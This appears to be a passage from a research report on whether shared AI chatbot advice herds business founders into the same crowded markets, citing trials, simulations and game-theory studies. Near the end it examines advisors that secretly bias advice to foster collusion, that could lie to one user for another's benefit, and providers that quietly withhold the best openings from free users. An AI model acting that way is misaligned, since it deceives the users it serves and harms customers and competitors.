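If an AI model becomes available in some regions before others, researchers could look for evidence by comparing new firms in the two groups during the gap. According to Lu and colleagues, Zhou and Lee (2024) did something similar for art, tracking more than four million digital works by over 50,000 users. They found that artists' work became more alike after the artists adopted image generators. But the artists chose when to adopt, so they may have been changing their style anyway.

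Even if access were random, people who received a general-purpose model would get help with coding and marketing as well as advice. Staggering access to a single feature would be more informative. For example, a company whose model is already available everywhere could release a tool for suggesting business ideas in some regions before others.

Outages have the same problem, because they interrupt every use of the model at once. They also usually last hours, while choosing a market takes weeks, so people can ask ChatGPT again when it comes back. Outages could still help measure the effect of AI-written descriptions by showing how the wording of product listings changes when people have to write their own.

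Updates that change a model's recommendations seem most promising. Suppose 10,000 people in a region ask a model for a business idea each quarter, and an update raises the share whose first suggestion is mobile dog grooming from 5% to 25%. That is 2,000 more people, and if one in 50 of them acts on the suggestion, the region gets 40 extra groomers.

If about 400 groomers normally start in a region each quarter, random variation has a standard deviation of about 20, so an increase of 40 in one region could just about be chance. Across 25 such regions, the increase would be 1,000, while the standard deviation of the total would be only about 100. But if only one person in 500 acted on the suggestion, the total increase would also be about 100, and a study that found no effect would not show that the advice had none.

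Dog grooming might also become fashionable around the time of the model update. Researchers could allow for this by comparing regions where many people use the updated model with regions where most people use another company's model. If the fashion reached both groups but the extra grooming firms appeared mainly in the first, shared advice would be a likely cause. Dog grooming is a useful test case because an update that improves a model's coding does little to make grooming cheaper.

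Researchers need to record the recommendations before and after each update, since companies eventually withdraw old models. They would put the same few hundred questions to each version many times, with different budgets, skills and towns. They would also need to choose which updates to study by how much the recommendations changed, before looking at which firms opened. Otherwise, with frequent updates and hundreds of trades, they could always find a few trades where recommendations and openings happened to change together.

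Another approach is to compare pairs of founders. If advice affects what people start, two founders who consulted the same model should choose the same business more often than two who consulted different models. The difference

agreement rate with the same model − agreement rate with different models

would remove much of the effect of cheap coding and new technology, which are available to users of every major model. It would miss any convergence that comes from different models giving the same advice. The comparison should also be between founders in similar places with similar backgrounds, because programmers may prefer one company's model and would choose similar businesses without it.

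Shared errors could provide even clearer evidence. Suppose users of one model get the false answer that a state requires no licence for food trucks, or an estimate of a car detailer's earnings that is far too high. If they then enter those trades more often than users of other models do, lower costs or a new technology would not explain the difference well. Founders who never used the model could still copy those who did, so researchers would need to check who entered first.

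The AI companies have the best data for such studies. OpenAI has already identified prospective founders among ChatGPT users, as Wadman's estimate shows. It could count how often the model recommended each trade in each region and month, and publish the totals without revealing individual conversations. Researchers could then match the totals to business registrations, and later to tax records, to see whether the extra groomers earned less than people who started other businesses.

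## Advice given at scale and ways to spread people out

A trial that advises a few hundred people can't show whether the advice still works once their competitors have it too. Researchers have tested this with job seekers and school applicants by varying how many people in an area received advice. The benefit disappeared at scale in one case and largely survived in another.

### Job advice that stopped working

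Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, gave unemployed people in Denmark an online dashboard that showed information about vacancies and suggested occupations to consider. In an experiment covering 93,764 people, they randomly set the share of job seekers in each municipality who would get no advice (10%, 40% or 100%), then randomly chose which individuals would get it. The share of advised job seekers therefore also varied between the wider regions where people look for work.

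In regions where fewer than half of job seekers were exposed to online job search advice, it raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5%. Where more than three quarters received it, recipients did no better than people without it, according to *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, Altmann and colleagues' summary of their own research. They attribute the lost benefit to competition among recipients, because the advice had led people to apply for similar vacancies.

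Advising more people can therefore do less good in total. Suppose the advice raises recipients' earnings by 9% when half of all job seekers get it, but not at all when 80% do. If it doesn't affect anyone else's earnings, average earnings rise by 4.5% in the first case and stay the same in the second. Expanding the advice from half to 80% of job seekers would eliminate the original recipients' gains without helping the new ones.

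*Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) found large benefits from a similar tool, which automatically suggested suitable occupations to long-term unemployed people and added those occupations to their searches. Recipients were more likely to find a stable job and found more jobs in the suggested occupations. Those benefits could also fade if everyone in a region used the tool, unless it sent people to different occupations.

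### School advice in Chile

*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites Neilson (2026) as documenting congestion from information and recommendation tools in Chile's school system. Two other studies that Neilson co-wrote report more favourable results.

The first study is *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (Allende, Gallego and Neilson, 2019, revised 2026). In 2010, the researchers showed parents at randomly chosen preschools a short video about choosing a school and gave them a report card on nearby schools. Their children later scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests. The researchers then used a model of 53 urban markets to estimate what would happen if all families got the information.

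With unlimited places, giving parents better information would raise the average quality of low-income children's schools by 0.19 standard deviations. Crowding at popular schools would cut that gain roughly in half. But better-informed parents also give schools more reason to improve, and in the model this more than makes up for the crowding.

Founders can't count on a similar response. A school that wants more pupils can teach better, but opening more cleaning firms in a town doesn't make its households need more cleaning. Lower prices would bring in some extra customers, though probably not enough for every new firm to earn what its founder expected.

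In the second study, *Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions*, Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025) observed advice at scale directly by randomising whole local markets in a trial with 379,460 applicants. Families in the treated markets received a list of nearby schools by email and WhatsApp, with their estimated chance of admission to each. For comparison, a smaller trial treated only families who lived at least half a kilometre apart.

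Sending the messages to families across whole markets reduced the share of children left without a place, and the researchers detected no harmful congestion. The small trial overstated the benefit only modestly. The work is still in progress, but it suggests that advice can still help when it is given at scale. One likely reason is that the messages included admission chances, which discourage families from relying on schools that are hard to get into. A founder who asks a chatbot about a trade usually gets no comparable estimate of how crowded the local market will be.

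### Investors who use the same chatbot

Evidence that AI advice makes competitors act alike comes mainly from finance. *When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a natural experiment in cryptocurrency markets. Ballestero and colleagues cite it as field evidence that access to generative AI leads to algorithmic monoculture.

Studies of share trading have used ChatGPT outages, since investors can trade within minutes. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared people's trades with the opinions an AI model would form about companies. Small investors' trades began to match these opinions more closely almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, but matched them less closely during outages. The weaker match during outages makes it harder to attribute the change to something else that happened around the release.

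Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume also fell during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), reports that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. So the market as a whole can work better even when investors act more alike.

That could change as more people use these tools. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors used generative AI for investment decisions.

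### A freight market that partly corrected itself

The freight simulation by Ezaki and colleagues shows how prices and limited capacity can undo crowding. In it, 50 shippers (firms with goods to send) each had a language model rank three of 20 carriers every day for 30 days. The load went to the highest-ranked carrier with room. If all three were full, the load did not ship and the shipper paid for the delay.

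Each carrier adjusted its price daily by the rule

new price = old price × [1 + 0.1 × (tonnage requested/capacity − 1)]

within set limits. A carrier with requests for five times its capacity would therefore raise its price by 40%.

On the first day, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of first choices when all the shippers used a GPT model. Claude and Gemini had the same favourite as GPT when they saw the same set of carriers. By the end of the month, the top three's share had fallen to about 42%, still more than twice what random choices would have produced. In one run, the early favourite's price reached the upper limit within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%.

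Capacity limits did the most to spread shippers across carriers. When prices adjusted at a fifth of the original speed, the favourite carrier kept 41% of first choices on the second day, compared with 23% at the original speed, but its share at the end of the month was about the same in both cases. Full carriers had to turn loads away, so shippers tried others. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 per unit and halved the shippers' gains.

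The overflow also helped carriers with poor or missing ratings. One excellent carrier started with a rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It got work when others were full or expensive, and after 81 loads its rating had risen to 0.84, close to its true reliability of 0.90. This would help with the problem Hedden and Raghavan described, where a few early failures put everyone off a good option. If crowding pushes some founders into a neglected trade, others can learn that it pays.

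These results probably overstate how similar real shippers' choices would be, because all 50 simulated shippers used the same prompt and differed only in their stated priorities. The simulation also had no carriers entering or leaving, so it can't show how a market recovers from too many new firms.

### When the money is already spent

By the time low earnings show a founder that a market is full, the founder may already have paid for equipment, so the choice is harder to correct than that of a shipper, who can replace a full carrier the same day.

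Suppose a caterer would earn $71,000 a year without rivals, and each rival reduces this by $2,000. A kitchen costs $30,000, lasts three years and can be resold for $6,000 if the owner quits early. The alternative is a job that pays $40,000.

The kitchen costs $10,000 a year, so entry is worthwhile only if a caterer earns at least $50,000. The town therefore has room for 11 caterers, who would earn $51,000 each. But a caterer who already owns a kitchen recovers only its resale price by quitting, which is equivalent to $2,000 a year. Owners will therefore stay as long as they each earn more than $42,000, and the town can have up to 15 caterers before earnings fall below that.

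If shared advice brings in 20 people, five will quit and lose $24,000 each. The other 15 will stay for three years in a market they would not have entered if they had known how many others were coming. After paying for the kitchen, each of them will be $7,000 a year worse off than in the job.

A cleaning business needs only a few hundred dollars of equipment, so the earnings that attract founders are almost the same as those that make them quit. Low earnings can then reduce overcrowding fairly quickly, provided the founders can get their old jobs back. Advice that spreads people out is therefore most valuable in trades with high upfront costs, where price signals arrive too late to prevent the losses.

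### Recommendations that allow for other recipients

Chiang and colleagues designed such advice for New York City, where about 72,000 students a year rank high school programs and a central algorithm assigns places. They wanted to tell students from certain middle schools about strong programs nearby where those students had an estimated 99% or better chance of admission.

The obvious method, recommending every suitable program to every student, can make some programs less safe to apply to. The 99% acceptance rate applies only if other students don't change their applications. In simulations where 20% of students followed a recommendation, the acceptance rate among these supposedly safe applicants fell below 80% at 7 of the 56 programs. When half of students followed one, the rate fell below 80% at 15 programs.

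The researchers' alternative works as follows:

1. List the programs that suit each student, based on the program's results, the travel time and the student's chance of admission.
2. Predict demand. Take the previous year's applications, assume that some share of students put a recommended program at the top of their list, and rerun the assignment.
3. Wherever the acceptance rate falls too low, reduce the number of students who may receive that recommendation. Repeat until every program passes.
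4. Give this year's students different lists within those limits, with priority for students who would otherwise get few recommendations or none.

In the last step, a computer maximises the sum of √k over all students, where k is the number of programs recommended to a student. A student's first recommendation adds 1 to the sum, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32, so the sum rises more when a recommendation goes to someone who has none than to someone who already has two.

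The table shows the simulated results when 20% of students follow a recommendation. The match rate is the share of students who got into a recommended program, among those whose application to one was considered.

| Method | Recommendations | Students who got any | Match rate | Students placed in a recommended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend everything suitable | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
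| Limits only | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Limits and priority for short lists | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

The full method made about 10,000 fewer recommendations than the obvious one but placed more students. It helped most among students with only one suitable program, whose match rate rose from 52% to 76%.

In a randomised trial during the 2025–26 admissions season, the team then emailed recommendations to the families of 444 students and compared these students with 822 others. In the first group, 16.4% applied to a program recommended to them, while 10.5% of the others applied to a program they would have been recommended. In the first group, 5.6% got a place in such a program, compared with 3.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). No student in the first group was rejected by a recommended program.

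That last result is weak evidence about congestion. Only about 73 students applied to a recommended program, and they were spread over 15 programs, so even the obvious method might have caused few rejections. The trial shows that people respond to such recommendations, but the evidence that the limits prevent crowding comes from the simulations.

Chiang and colleagues cite two other practical uses of congestion-aware recommendations. Behaghel and colleagues (2024) worked with France's public employment services on recommendations designed to maximise employment, and Rios and colleagues (2023) improved match rates in two dating markets.

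### Adapting the method to founders

An advisor to founders would have to rank markets lower when they are close to capacity. Suppose a town has room for one more cleaner and one more tutor. Ana would earn $60,000 as a cleaner or $55,000 as a tutor, and Ben would earn $60,000 as a cleaner or $40,000 as a tutor. Ranking by earnings alone would send both into cleaning, which has room for only one of them.

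Now the advisor subtracts a penalty from the crowded market's score and raises it until the expected number of entrants fits. The penalty only affects the ranking, and nobody pays it. At a penalty of $10,000, cleaning scores 50,000 for both Ana and Ben, so Ana's best option becomes tutoring while Ben's is still cleaning. Together they earn $115,000. If they swapped, they would earn $100,000, so the penalty leaves the place in cleaning to the person with the worse alternative. Private randomness could also separate them, but it would pick the worse arrangement half the time.

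The freight simulation tested simpler remedies, including showing each shipper a different short, random list of carriers. For the GPT model, the top three carriers' final share was between 26% and 31% with lists of up to ten carriers, but 43% when every shipper saw all 20. Shorter lists can hide the best option from someone who needs it, although shippers in this simulation did better with them.

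Using several companies' models made no clearly detectable difference in the freight task, whereas in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment different models clashed much less often than copies of one model. This is probably because naming a colour has many equally good answers, while the freight models were all given the same prices and ratings and mostly picked the same carrier as best. Chatbots that look up the same local business data may likewise recommend the same market.

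Showing each carrier's remaining capacity worked best. It reduced the top three carriers' final share from 46% to 29% and roughly doubled the shippers' gains, mostly because fewer loads went without a carrier. The combined gains of carriers and shippers also rose, so the shippers' benefit didn't come entirely out of the carriers' profits.

The figures on the freight display updated during the day as each load took up space. This matters because a snapshot can send everyone to the same opening, as the shared warning did in the traffic game. For founders, a count of firms from last year's register would be a snapshot, while a public list that people join when they sign a lease would be closer to the freight display.

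More transparency isn't always better, though. *Congestion and Information Design in Matching Markets* (Escobar and Montes, 2025) shows that telling students exactly how many school places exist can be worse than withholding some of that information. An earlier version (Escobar and Montes, 2024) explains that students search too hard when they learn that places are scarce, and each student's extra effort leads others to search more. Founders who read that a town has room for only two more bakeries might similarly rush to sign a lease before anyone else.

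### Advice to hold back

An advisor that can keep competitors from crowding a market can also help them overcharge customers. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz and colleagues tested this with the quantity experiment described earlier. Participants in groups of three each chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

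In equilibrium each person makes 24.75 units and earns about 613. If all three cut back to 16.5, each earns about 817, a third more. This is hard to sustain without an agreement, because one person who produced 33 units while the others stayed at 16.5 would earn 1,089.

Most of the advice was honest, meaning it recommended the best response to what rivals had just produced. In one version, the algorithm subtracted 8.25 units from that recommendation, the difference between the two outcomes. Participants knew that their advice was individual but not that it was biased. They kept underproducing and earned higher profits, which was a form of collusion without any contact between them.

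If everyone followed the biased advice fully, the three producers would gain 613 in total, but customers would lose about 1,531, two and a half times as much.

People may have responded more strongly to individual advice than to shared advice because the individual advice was better. The algorithm tailored it to each person's rivals, while the shared version averaged the recommendations for all three. The experiment did not test shared, biased advice. Rebholz and colleagues cite Hunold and Werner (2025) for evidence that such advice can help sellers collude on prices.

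The best-known real case is RealPage, whose software recommended rents to many large American landlords using data from their competitors. The US Justice Department alleged in 2024 that the software helped landlords raise rents together. Regulators are also watching newer tools. Ballestero and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that companies with a mature AI governance program should ask whether a tool helps them coordinate with competitors.

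When an advisor serves founders, the danger is that it keeps people out of markets that still have room. In the Cournot example from the section on entry theory, seven firms enter when entry is free, and three would be best for society. But founders' combined profit is highest with one firm. That firm would earn 15 and charge four times the price that seven firms would. Total welfare would be 23, lower than the 24.5 with seven firms.

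In this example, an advisor that maximised its users' combined profit would therefore do more damage than the crowding it prevented. A safer rule is to recommend a market until the expected number of entrants reaches the market's capacity. That protects founders from unforeseen losses, but not their profits from competition.

### When a provider gains by coordinating its users

Shaki and colleagues analyse what providers would do if they cared about the total payoff of all their users. A provider that advises several people in the same interaction can consider the harm they do to each other, which no single user has a reason to take into account.

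The first example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each lose 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 5. One provider advises 90% of players and another advises the remaining 10%. The large provider's users mostly meet each other, so it tells them to cooperate, and they lose 2.3 on average. The small provider tells its users to defect, and they lose only 0.4 on average because they usually meet cooperators.

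The market entry game works in a similar way. In the earlier example, with 20 people and a capacity of eight, each extra entrant lowers every other entrant's payoff by 2. If people decide separately, nobody ends up better off, but a provider that advises all 20 would send in only four, who would each gain 8.

Now suppose the provider advises 18 of the potential entrants and the other two always enter. The provider's best choice is to send in three of its users. Each of the five entrants gains 6, including both outsiders, but the provider's users gain an average of only 1 because 15 of them stay out. If at least eight outsiders are ready to enter, they can fill the market themselves, and holding users back achieves nothing. Coordination therefore helps a provider's users only when the provider advises most of the likely entrants, and even then the people it doesn't advise benefit most.

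A provider with a large share of users has an advantage when people gain by choosing the same thing. In Shaki and colleagues' second example, three players choose between two actions, and those in the majority share a prize. A provider with 90% of players can usually put its users in the majority. Founders may face a similar situation when they choose a technical standard.

Advising an intermediate share of players can also be best. In a third game, ten players choose among 100 actions, and only groups of exactly four share a prize. A provider that advises four players earns them an average of 12.25, while one that advises five earns them an average of about 10 because one of its users is always left out.

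Shaki and colleagues prove that providers that deal with each other repeatedly could sustain almost any outcome that gives each provider more than it could guarantee itself alone. The providers could do this by punishing those that break the pattern, even without seeing which provider advised whom. In principle, rival AI companies could therefore jointly hold back their users without making an agreement, and regulators would find this harder to detect than a shared pricing tool.

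This is a theory about what could happen. It assumes that users follow instructions and stay with one provider, and that the provider knows everyone's market share. A founder who gets discouraging advice can ask another chatbot, and providers may not want to discourage customers they hope to keep.

### What an advisor would need to know, and what it should tell users

To allow for crowding, an advisor would have to predict how many people are about to enter each local market. Suppose 300 people in a county ask a model about starting a car detailing business this quarter, and one in 50 of them starts one, which adds six new detailers. If the model's users make up half of all potential founders and the other half start businesses at the same rate, the county should expect 12.

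The provider knows how many questions it receives but usually not how many people act on the answers. If only one in 150 does, the county will get four new detailers instead of 12, and an advisor that assumed one in 50 would discourage people from entering a market that still has room. Chiang and colleagues faced the same uncertainty and set cautious limits, designed to keep acceptance rates at 95% even if 40% of students followed the recommendations. A provider could improve its estimates over time by asking users what they decided or by comparing its forecasts with business registrations.

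The advisor would also need to know how many customers the area has, how many firms already serve them, and which founders have good alternatives. Giving each user a different persona wouldn't provide this information. Some of it is private, but the advisor needs only totals to estimate crowding, so it wouldn't have to tell one user about another's plans.

It is harder to say whether the advisor can spread people out and still be honest with each of them. In the earlier example, Ana would earn $5,000 more as the town's new cleaner than as a tutor. If the advisor told her that tutoring pays better, it would be lying to her for Ben's benefit. It could instead tell her that cleaning would pay slightly more if nobody else entered, but that it expects someone else to take the last opening. She could then decide for herself, and the advisor could be equally frank with Ben.

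Advising each user loyally but separately doesn't solve the problem, because both end up in cleaning. If they would earn $35,000 each there, both do better under the rule that separates them. They would probably accept that rule in advance, before knowing who would get the better place. That argument is weaker when the rule keeps someone out of business altogether, since that person may gain nothing from it.

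New York avoided much of this conflict by recommending to each student only programs that were good for that student. School officials decided against recommending weaker programs to relieve the pressure on strong ones. Families could still look up any other program and their child's chances there, and apply wherever they liked. An advisor to founders could likewise vary its suggestions only among markets that suit a person about equally well, and answer truthfully when someone asks about a market it didn't suggest.

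Commercial incentives could make this harder. Once a provider can predict which markets have room, it could reserve the best openings for paying subscribers and give everyone else the next best. That would also spread people out, but free users would need to know that the best openings were missing from their lists.
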